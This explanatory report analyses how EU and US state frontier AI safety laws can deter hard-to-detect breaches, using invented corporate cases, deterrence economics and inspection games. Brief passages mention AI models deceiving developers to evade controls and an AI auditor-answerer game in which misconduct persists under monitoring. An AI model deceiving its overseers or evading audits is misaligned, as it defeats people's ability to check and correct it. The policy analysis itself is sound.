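# Graduated enforcement of AI safety rules when violations are hard to detect

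## What the rules require and why breaches are hard to see

Under graduated enforcement, an authority increases sanctions, scrutiny or both after each breach it detects, and may relax them after good conduct. Tax offices and pollution inspectors have long used versions of it. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2024, legislators in Europe and the United States have passed four laws that bind them: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Two of these laws set a higher maximum fine for repeated breaches. The EU and California rules already apply. New York's start on 1 January 2027, as do some of Illinois's.

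Under graduated enforcement, the penalty rises with each detected breach, so it cannot rise unless an authority detects the first one. A frontier developer that breaks a safety rule may leave no evidence outside its own computers, whereas a factory that dumps waste leaves evidence in the river.

### Two invented breaches

Suppose that before releasing a model, a developer runs a capability evaluation (a test of what the model can do) to see whether it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The result suggests that it could. Managers tell the team to leave the result out of the release documents, and they release the model on schedule. This report calls this case the hidden evaluation.

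An outsider sees a document that lists other tests and summarizes them reassuringly, and every summary may be accurate. Nothing in the document shows that a test is missing. An outsider could put similar questions to the released model and get alarming answers, but that would show only that the model is dangerous, not that the company knew. The evidence that it knew is in test logs, internal messages and the memories of a few staff.

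Suppose a developer promises to block requests about dangerous pathogens with a filter. The filter is a safeguard, meaning any measure that prevents or limits harm from a model. Some months after release, it is irritating paying customers in legitimate biology labs, so an engineer loosens it, but nobody changes the published promise. We call this case the weakened safeguard.

Weakening a filter on harmful requests leaves more evidence than hiding an evaluation, because anyone with an account can send the same request in March and in June and compare the answers. But a model that answers what it once refused may be a newer version, or the company may have retuned the filter to block fewer harmless questions and more harmful ones. A tester with a few hundred prompts will struggle to tell these changes from a weakened safeguard. An outsider would probably see nothing if the company had instead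 weakened a security control around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a system for monitoring how staff use the model.

### What developers must do

The three state laws follow one template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. They address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful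 human oversight, or evading control.

The central duty concerns the safety framework, a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and applying safeguards. California's statute, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with such a framework. The statute lists ten topics for the framework to address, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the developer's internal use of its models. It does not specify how strict the thresholds must be or which safeguards to choose, so in effect the state enforces rules that the developer has written.

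A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. So a company that loosens its filter has probably complied with the state laws if it publishes a revised promise and explains the change. It breaches them if it loosens the filter while the old promise stands. A vaguely worded framework is also harder to breach, since many different filters could satisfy a promise of "appropriate" filtering.

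The hidden evaluation may breach a different duty. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. This covers only assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's framework. Leaving out a test that the framework called for is a plain breach, but if a team ran the test on its own initiative, the developer can argue that it didn't have to report it.

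Enforcement then depends on the ban on false statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A manager who read the bad result and then signed off on "low risk" would struggle to claim that exemption if someone could show that the manager had read the result.

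The template also limits what the public sees. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Large developers send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

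Incident reporting doesn't fill this gap, because neither invented breach triggers it. A "critical safety incident" is tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A loosened filter doesn't qualify until someone exploits it and catastrophic harm results. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allow 72 hours. All three shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

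The EU requires more than consistency with a published plan. Its strictest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those capable of large-scale damage to health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the European market. *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure (copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They may use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that announced it had weakened its filter could therefore still be in breach in Europe if the remaining safeguards no longer dealt with the risk.

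### What a breach can cost

In California, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, with no higher maximum for repeat offenders. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law) allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and Illinois sets the same amounts. In Europe, the maximum depends on the size of the company, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*.

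| Law | Cap, first breach | Cap, later breaches | Who imposes it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | A court, in a suit by the Attorney General | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | A court, in a suit by the Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | A court, in a suit by the Attorney General | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
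| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | European Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

The two kinds of cap differ greatly for large developers. The EU's percentage cap exceeds its fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, while a $1 million cap would be about 0.005% of revenues of $20 billion.

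New York's penalties were once ten times higher. The version that legislators passed in 2025, which still appears in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), an amending bill of January 2026 reduced both amounts and moved the start of enforcement to 2027. The penalty for a later violation is still three times the penalty for a first.

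New York and Illinois also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, or for leaving false information in it uncorrected. This is the only penalty in the state laws that grows with time. The statutes do not specify whether a filter that stays weakened for ninety days counts as one violation or ninety.

The rules also take effect at different times. California's framework and reporting duties have applied throughout 2026, as the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) sets out. Illinois will not require developers to have a framework until 2028, when it will also start to require an annual outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes that audit mandate as the first in the United States. In Europe, the Commission can use its enforcement powers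 on models that were on the market before August 2025 only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the fines.

Congress could still override the American rules in the table. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026 two members of the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, produced a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By early December Congress had not overridden the state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the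 Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

The state laws already offer a gentler route to federal rules. California and New York let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Illinois extends this option to its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires outside audits.

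### The European steps from question to fine

The state laws provide no step between a violation and a lawsuit, whereas the EU's AI Act gives the Commission, and the AI Office within it, a series of increasingly strong powers.

Enforcement starts with a request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires the provider to keep, or for any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Before sending the request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

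If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also permits evaluations to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, so an insufficient answer is not always necessary. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other means, including source code. Here too, dialogue may come first, covering internal testing and safeguards, the subjects of the two invented breaches. A regulation setting out the procedures for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

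The European Commission can then issue orders. *Article 93* lets it request that a provider take measures to meet its general obligations, reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that expects an order can offer commitments during the dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. This would be a likely outcome for the weakened safeguard, with the company restoring the filter to its old setting and paying nothing.

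Fines under Article 101 are the last power in the series. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, hear the provider's reply, and find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. To set the amount, it weighs the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

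The Commission can fine a company for an infringement without first requesting measures. Obstruction is a separate ground for a fine, so a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The developer with the hidden evaluation must therefore hand over the bad result or commit a second infringement, but only if the Commission thinks to ask for all its test results on biological weapons.

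### Detection probability

The chance of getting caught is easier to reason about as a chain than as a single number. Somebody has to notice the breach, the authority has to prove it, and the proof has to end in a sanction. The detection probability is the product of the three:

detection probability = P(noticed) × P(proved, once noticed) × P(sanctioned, once proved)

If the probabilities of the three steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.05, so only one breach in twenty leads to a sanction. Multiplying that probability by the size of the sanction gives the expected penalty, which a company concerned only with money would weigh against the gain from the breach. The expected penalty is $50,000 at California's maximum of $1 million, and €30 million at the €600 million ceiling for the developer with a €20 billion turnover.

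The two hypothetical breaches can have similarly low totals for different reasons. Very few people are in a position to notice the hidden evaluation, but once an investigator has the test logs, the case is strong. Its total might be 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.02. The weakened safeguard is easier to notice but harder to prove, because the authority must show what the filter did before, what the framework promised, and that the change was not an ordinary update. Its total is perhaps 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.05. These figures are illustrative guesses, but they suggest that a remedy for one breach may do little for the other. For example, better public testing of released models would help with the weakened safeguard but hardly at all with the hidden evaluation.

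Finally, in all three states only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The office may well assign its lawyers to other cases rather than spend years litigating against one of the richest companies in the world for at most $1 million on a first violation.

### Which laws escalate, and how

After detecting a breach, a regulator can raise fines, so that repeating the same conduct costs the company more. It can also increase its scrutiny of a company with a bad record, through more frequent inspections or heavier reporting, or tighten restrictions, up to ordering a model off the market.

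California's law contains none of the three. A court may penalize a severe violation more harshly than a trivial one, but the maximum penalty is the same for a tenth violation as for a first.

New York and Illinois escalate enforcement only by raising fines for repeat violations. Both states' reporting duties, and Illinois's annual audit, are the same for a developer with no violations as for one with five. Neither penalty section provides for an order to withdraw a model. New York's 2025 text let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, but the amended section omits this provision.

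If each breach independently has a 0.05 probability of being detected, the first sanction would come on average at the twentieth breach, and the first at the $3 million rate at the fortieth. But the authority may not find breaches one at a time. An investigation into one hidden evaluation might turn up six more, and the maximum penalty would then depend on whether six of the seven count as "subsequent", a word neither statute defines. A single lawsuit could reach $19 million if it means any violation after the first, but only $7 million if it means a violation after an earlier penalty.

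In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can increase both scrutiny and restrictions, from a letter to an inspection of the model to its withdrawal, at its discretion and according to its level of concern in a given case. Earlier breaches do not automatically move a company to a stricter measure. The cap on fines is the same for a repeat offender, and Article 101 does not list past infringements among the factors that set the amount, though the Commission could presumably treat a repeated breach as more serious.

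## The case for larger penalties

The simplest case for larger penalties assumes that a company breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. If regulators catch few breaches, the penalties they impose must be large enough to make up for the breaches they miss. On this view, making the first fine large enough to affect the company's decision matters more than tripling the fine for a second violation, as New York does.

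### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders face different costs and benefits from other people, but they need not have different motives. For a company that cares only about money, the condition comes down to one line:

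breach if gain > detection probability × sanction

To deter a breach, the sanction must exceed the gain from it divided by the probability of detection. If the authority catches every breach, a sanction slightly above the gain is enough. If it catches 10% of breaches, the sanction must be more than ten times the gain, and if it catches 2%, more than fifty times.

Catching more breaches means spending more on police, judges and investigators, whereas a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the state. Suppose offenders are indifferent to risk, so that a 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters them exactly as much as a certain loss of $100. A government can then halve its detection probability, double its fine and save on police without changing the number of offences. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy is a detection probability close to zero and a fine high enough to compensate. The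 case is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a rare, large fine then deters them more than a frequent, small one with the same expected loss.

The argument fails if offenders like risk. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and early estimates for seven American felonies mostly supported this. In Becker's framework, this implies that offenders on balance prefer risk, in which case the best policy keeps the chance of detection above zero. Frontier developers may or may not prefer risk. A company racing its rivals might accept a small chance of a ruinous fine in return for a large lead, and a rare, heavy fine would deter it less than the fine's expected value suggests.

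Some economists base the fine on the harm instead of the gain. In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell (1990) divide the harm by the detection probability and add the cost of imposing the fine. If a polluter does $10,000 of damage, has a 50% chance of getting caught and costs the state $3,000 to fine, the right fine is $23,000. A polluter who still profits under this rule pays, on average, for both the damage and the state's expense, so Polinsky and Shavell see no reason to stop the pollution.

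For AI safety, fines based on harm and fines based on the developer's gain can differ greatly. Suppose a breach adds one chance in a thousand of a $1 billion accident, an expected harm of $1 million. At a detection probability of 5%, the harm-based fine is $20 million plus enforcement costs. If the developer gains $50 million from the breach, a fine meant to prevent it must exceed $1 billion. The choice depends partly on whether the developer's gain should count as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, objected to counting such gains for ordinary crime, and asked what evidence there was that society values an offender's gains from murder or arson. Releasing a useful model early differs from those crimes because customers benefit too. But if the safety rules are meant to work as prohibitions, the fine has to be based on the developer's gain.

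### Evasion as a gamble

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax. Sandmo explains in *An Evasive Topic* that their taxpayer resembles an investor dividing savings between a safe asset and a risky one. Reported income is the safe asset because the taxpayer knows how much tax is due on it. Hidden income is the risky asset because the taxpayer pays no tax on it if nobody notices, but pays a penalty rate higher than the normal tax rate if somebody does.

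Call the tax rate t, the penalty rate θ and the detection probability p. Hiding one dollar saves t with probability 1 − p, and costs an extra θ − t with probability p. The expected gain is

(1 − p)t − p(θ − t) = t − pθ

so it pays to hide some income whenever t is greater than pθ.

Even cautious taxpayers would hide the first dollar at these odds, because a very small gamble carries almost no risk. Caution affects only how much they hide. The same applies to the weakened safeguard. A developer can loosen a filter by degrees, so the model predicts that a cautious company would loosen it slightly. Hiding an evaluation is closer to all or nothing, so a cautious company might decline that gamble even if it would gain on average.

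Critics point out that the model seems to predict that almost everyone will evade tax. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays at any detection probability below one half, and realistic audit rates are well below 10%. Sandmo replies that people act on the probability they perceive, which may be much higher than the true one. Employers also report wages directly to the tax office, which makes hiding them pointless. Some taxpayers would also feel guilty, and Sandmo adds this guilt to the condition for evasion as a "conscience tax", so the normal tax rate must exceed the expected penalty rate by some margin before evasion becomes attractive.

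Experiments can test how real taxpayers respond, but the replies already suggest where frontier developers differ. No third party reports the result of a test that a company ran on its own computers, the way an employer reports wages to the tax authority. Conscience may still restrain the staff who know the result, and a company that believes regulators are watching closely may behave well even if they aren't.

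### A breach worth $50 million

Suppose the developer with the hidden evaluation would otherwise have to delay its release, and that releasing on schedule is worth $50 million to it. The figures in this example are illustrative.

If a company gains $50 million from a breach, a single fine of $1 million, California's maximum, leaves it $49 million ahead even if detection is certain. The $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for a later violation leaves it $47 million ahead. Even the $30 million in New York's original text would not have deterred the breach, because the company would still have come out $20 million ahead.

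At a detection probability of 10%, the total sanction has to reach $500 million. In California, the Attorney General would need to prove 500 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each. In New York or Illinois, 168 violations would be enough if every one after the first counted as a later violation. The statutes do not specify how a court should count violations.

The EU's percentage cap is $600 million for the developer with a turnover of $20 billion (treating euros and dollars as equal). If the Commission imposes the maximum, a detection probability above about 8.3% is enough to deter a breach. If it imposes half, the threshold doubles to 16.7%. The earlier rough guesses for the two invented breaches were 5% for the weakened safeguard and 2% for the hidden evaluation, both too low for even the maximum fine to deter. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion, or 5% of turnover,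 for the first breach and $2.5 billion, or 12.5%, for the second.

Article 101 also bases the cap on turnover from the preceding financial year, so the cap lags behind a fast-growing company's current turnover. If the developer's turnover was $4 billion in that year, the cap is $120 million even if it now earns $20 billion, and the detection probability must exceed 41.7% to deter the violation. If turnover was below about $1.7 billion, the cap is less than the gain, so even certain detection would not deter the violation.

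A modest increase in fines may also improve compliance less in frontier AI than in other industries. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) describes a standard model of pollution control in which each plant complies if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty. When there are thousands of plants with widely varying costs, a slightly higher penalty will usually bring a few more into compliance. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a similar increase might not change what any of them does.

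### When the regulator decides how often to look

The arithmetic so far has assumed a fixed probability of detection. In practice, a regulator chooses how often to inspect, and it has less reason to inspect if it expects to find nothing. The inspection game, a model from game theory, includes this choice. Rauhut and Junker (2009) describe the game for criminals and police in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, building on work by the political scientist George Tsebelis. The table below replaces the criminal and the police with a developer and a regulator.

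| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaches | Developer: g − f; regulator: r − k | Developer: g; regulator: 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer: 0; regulator: −k | Developer: 0; regulator: 0 |

Here g is the gain from the breach, f the fine, k the cost of an inspection, and r the regulator's reward for catching a breach, in credit or public approval. An inspection always finds a breach if there is one. The fine is larger than the gain, and the reward is larger than the cost of inspecting.

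The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which the developer breaches and the regulator inspects at random, each with the probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. Fixed choices are unstable. If the developer always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting, and the developer would then start to breach. The regulator would resume inspections, and the developer would return to compliance.

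Let the developer breach with probability s. An inspection then earns the regulator s × r − k on average, and staying away earns it nothing, so it is indifferent when

s = k/r

Let the regulator inspect with probability c. A breach then earns the developer g − c × f on average, and compliance earns it nothing, so it is indifferent when

c = g/f

In this game, the size of the fine affects only how often the regulator inspects. Suppose a breach gains the developer $50 million, an inspection costs $1 million, and catching a breach is worth $5 million to the regulator. With a fine of $100 million, the regulator inspects half the time and the developer breaches 20% of the time. If legislators raise the fine to $500 million, inspections fall to 10% and the developer still breaches 20% of the time. At any lower breach rate, inspections would cost more than they return, so the regulator would cut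 them until breaches became attractive again. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) states the general principle that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. Reducing breaches in this game therefore requires making inspections cheaper or making catches more rewarding for the regulator.

The paradox arises only when the fine exceeds the gain, so it does not justify the low American caps. A developer that gains $50 million from a breach and faces a $1 million fine will breach every time, however often the regulator inspects. In this example, raising the fine above $50 million would cut the breach rate from 100% to 20%, and further increases would have no effect on it.

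It also depends on a regulator that decides each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. A regulator that publicly commits to inspecting slightly more often than g/f deters the breach altogether, and a larger fine then lets it do so with fewer inspections, much as Becker argued. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reached a related result in a model of audits that check whether AI companies have removed people's data from trained models on request. Auditors got better value by disclosing how intensively they would inspect than by keeping it secret. Illinois's annual outside audit is such a commitment because the statute fixes its frequency.

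### What people do in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) proposes the inspection game as an explanation for why field studies often fail to find that harsher punishment reduces crime. Rauhut and Junker then tested it on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The players earned money in a quiz, and then half of them could steal from one another. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay to check for theft and earned a reward for catching it. A theft brought 5 points. The fine was 6 points in one half of each session and 25 in the other, and the order varied between sessions.

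In equilibrium, the higher fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. The fine had a stronger effect on thefts than on inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people don't fully think through their opponent's best reply. This gives only modest support to the case for large fines, because a developer with lawyers and economists may reason more carefully than these players did and so come closer to the equilibrium, where a larger fine doesn't reduce violations.

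In a newer experiment, when a person had set the sanction, enforcers chose more detection at higher sanctions, the opposite of what the game predicts. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three, in which one player could take money intended for the German Red Cross. Another player or a computer set the sanction, depending on the version, and a player acting as enforcer chose the detection probability at a cost. Each group played only once, however, so the enforcers never went through the repeated fruitless inspections that might have led them to cut back.

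The potential takers saw the sanction but not the detection probability. They were asked to guess the probability and paid for correct guesses, and their average guess was about the same at every level of sanction. If companies think the same way, a legislature can't count on higher fines to make them expect more inspections.

### Obstacles to very large fines

Becker's cheapest policy needs enormous fines, which legislators may not allow. Heyes quotes an earlier economist's remark that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair". New York cut its maximum fines by 90% before anyone had paid one. A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company's size, but not with what it gained from a breach. In the EU, a young developer with a turnover of €300 million faces a cap of €15 million even if it gained several times that from the breach.

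Another remedy is disgorgement, in which a court makes an offender hand over the profit from its offence. This ties the sanction to the gain, but it doesn't deter by itself, because a company that escapes detection keeps everything. At a detection probability of 10%, a company that must surrender a $50 million profit when caught still keeps $45 million on average. Removing the incentive would take a further fine of $450 million. Someone would also have to work out how much of the company's revenue came from the breach, which is not easy when the breach was an early release.

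A fine cannot take more than a company has. Polinsky and Shavell show that above a certain level of harm, the best available fine is the offender's entire wealth, and that even this deters too little. If a developer worth $20 billion has a 5% chance of losing everything, its expected loss is $1 billion, however many people the breach might kill. Companies can also reduce the wealth at risk. Heyes cites evidence that American corporations moved their most environmentally hazardous activities into subsidiaries with few assets. A fine based on turnover stops companies from limiting their losses this way only if the law also counts the parent company's turnover.

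Personal liability avoids part of this problem, because the manager who decides to hide an evaluation doesn't personally gain $50 million. If releasing on schedule earns her a $200,000 bonus and the detection probability is 5%, a personal sanction worth just over $4 million is enough to deter her. Few managers could pay that, but prison is an alternative. Becker converts a prison term into an equivalent sum of money, which is generally larger for people who could earn more outside, so even a short sentence is a large penalty for an executive. However, prison costs the public money, and an authority would have to prove what a particular person knew. If the sanction is only a fine, the company may reimburse her. All four AI laws impose their fines on companies.

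Very large fines can also weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a smaller offence instead of a larger one. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars and so may as well steal $5,000. Heyes makes the same point about pollution, where the size of the penalty influences whether a firm exceeds the limit, but by how much depends on how steeply the penalty rises with each additional unit. A low chance of detection makes this worse, because even moderate breaches then need fines close to the cap. If the cap is $600 million and the chance of detection is 10%, deterring a breach that gains a company $50 million takes a $500 million fine. The remaining $100 million can deter only another $10 million of gain, so a company that has already decided to hide one evaluation has little reason not to weaken its safeguards too.

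Larger fines also give companies more reason to conceal breaches and to fight cases in court. Heyes describes a model in which a higher fine could increase illegal dumping because firms respond by spending more to contest enforcement.

Finally, regulators sometimes punish the innocent, and vague rules make that more likely. Stigler observed that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence because it reduces the benefit of obeying the law. Suppose a developer that breaches has a 10% chance of a fine and one that complies has a 4% chance, because nobody can say exactly what "appropriate" filtering means. Breaching then raises the chance of a fine by only six percentage points, so a $500 million fine adds only $30 million to the expected penalty. Deterring the $50 million breach would take a fine of more than $833 million, and a compliant developer would then face an expected penalty of $33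 million.

Heyes notes that companies may respond to larger penalties by doing more than the rule requires, which might be welcome in AI safety. But a frontier developer writes its own safety framework, so it could protect itself more easily by promising fewer tests.

Regulators who fear making a mistake may also inspect less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an inspection game between two AI models, one that answers questions and one that audits the answers. Each false alarm lowers the auditor's payoff. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for misconduct reduces auditing but not misconduct, and a larger loss per false alarm increases misconduct.

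California's good-faith exemption and the EU's requirement of intent or negligence protect honest companies from some wrongful fines, but they also make it harder to prove a case against a company that hid something. That lowers the probability of detection, so deterrence requires an even larger fine.

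## The case for penalties that rise with each breach

If legislators won't allow fines of hundreds of millions of dollars, a regulator can still give a detected breach serious consequences by treating the company more strictly afterwards. It can inspect more often, stop accepting the company's promises, or move a step closer to taking the model off the market. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years then has more to lose than the fine.

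### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known design of this kind is the enforcement pyramid from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). At the base, the regulator tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The width of each layer represents the share of enforcement that happens there, and most cases end near the bottom. The steps differ between industries.

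Graduated enforcement starts with persuasion partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment. A mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also leads companies to look for loopholes and obey only the letter of each rule, and the state responds by writing ever narrower rules. Where technology changes quickly, detailed rules go out of date before anyone can enforce them, so the regulator has to rely on companies' cooperation anyway.

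The other reason for penalties that rise with each breach is that companies have different motives for obeying. Braithwaite had spent years watching inspections of nursing homes and coal mines, and often saw managers pay for improvements that no inspector would have forced them to make. They said they did it because it was the law, or because it was right. Threatening such people insults them and can turn them into opponents. But a regulator that only persuades will fail with companies that care about nothing except money. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked at the US price-control office during the Second World War. From that experience, he estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

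A regulator rarely knows whether a company cares only about profit or is conscientious. Ayres and Braithwaite propose tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory that the political scientist John Scholz had already applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, punishes it, and cooperates again once it complies. A company that cares only about profit does better by complying, because cheating benefits it for only one round before the regulator punishes it. A conscientious company complies anyway and is never punished. The regulator can therefore use the same strategy for both without knowing which it faces.

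### Why persuasion needs a severe last resort

A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. If a regulator's heaviest sanction is small, some breaches will be profitable even when it imposes that sanction. To solve both problems, Ayres and Braithwaite propose a long ladder of penalties, with mild steps that the regulator can use without a political fight and a top step that would seriously hurt any company. They expect persuasion to resolve more cases when the top step is more severe.

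The idea comes partly from a survey of 96 Australian regulators. One cluster of agencies had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or halting production on an oil rig, but rarely used them and rarely even prosecuted. The survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than the others, so its evidence is only suggestive. It is also unclear whether a government would use such a power against one of a handful of frontier developers.

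On this view, the American state laws are badly designed, because a lawsuit is too slow a response to a minor violation, and a maximum penalty of $1 million or $3 million is too small to deter a profitable one. The European Commission's powers look much more like an enforcement pyramid.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid, for a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed rules and automatic punishment. One step above self-regulation, companies write their own rules, and the state approves them and enforces them if the companies don't. California's safety frameworks are close to this, except that nobody approves them. If developers abused the arrangement, legislators could move up a step by requiring approval, and then another by setting the risk thresholds themselves.

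### When to move up and down

The regulator moves up to a heavier penalty when a company fails to respond. Delay has to count as a failure, because a company that can negotiate for months without penalty will do so, and save the cost of complying in the meantime. Before each step, the regulator gives a warning and enough time to comply, which makes the next step look fair as well as inevitable. Once the company complies, the regulator moves back down.

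If a company weakened a safety filter, the Commission would first ask about it, and the matter would end once the company restored the filter. If a tester found the filter weakened again six months later, the Commission would skip the dialogue, evaluate the model and impose a fine. A third lapse would lead to restrictions on the model. After two years without a breach, the Commission would go back to responding with a friendly letter first.

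None of this happens in the case of the hidden evaluation. The company appears to be cooperating, so the Commission has no reason to end their cordial dialogue. Tit-for-tat requires each player to see what the other did in the last round, and a regulator that cannot see a breach will keep cooperating indefinitely with a company that cheats.

The strategy also fails when the two sides deal with each other only once, because a company that expects no second round has no reason to comply in the first. Frontier developers deal with their regulators at every release, so this exception should not apply to them. It might apply if a company believed that a single release would decide the race with its rivals.

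The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found graduated sanctions in many communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. A first offender typically paid little, and a persistent one paid more or lost access. But farmers on the same canal can see who is taking too much water, whereas violations of AI safety rules can be hard to detect.

### Harrington's two groups

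Economists became interested in rising penalties while trying to explain why most American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators punished few of the many violators they caught. In Connecticut, according to Heyes, officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties averaging $221 in 21 cases. A firm that compared the cost of complying with the expected penalty, as offenders do in Becker's model, would have ignored the rules.

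*Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offered an explanation. It adapted an idea from *Incentive Generating State Dependent Penalty System* (Landsberger and Meilijson, 1982), in which a taxpayer's chance of an audit depends on their record. Harrington's regulator sorts firms into two groups. It inspects firms in the lenient group rarely and fines them lightly, but moves any firm caught in breach to the strict group, where it inspects more often and fines more heavily. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has a chance of returning to the lenient group.

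The numbers below come from Cason and Gangadharan's (2006) laboratory test of the model, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | Chance of an inspection each period, lenient group | 0.2 |
| p₂ | Chance of an inspection each period, strict group | 0.5 |
| F₁ | Fine for a breach, lenient group | 50 |
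| F₂ | Fine for a breach, strict group | 300 |
| c | Cost of complying for one period | 200 |
| u | Chance of returning to the lenient group after passing an inspection | 0.9 |
| β | Discount factor: the value now of 1 due next period | 0.9 |

In each period the firm either complies and pays c, or breaches and risks a fine. An inspection always reveals whether the firm complied. The firm wants to minimize its total cost over an unlimited future, with later costs discounted. This total is L if the firm is now in the lenient group and S if it is in the strict one.

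A firm that always complies pays 200 every period wherever it is, so its total is c/(1 − β) = 200/0.1 = 2,000.

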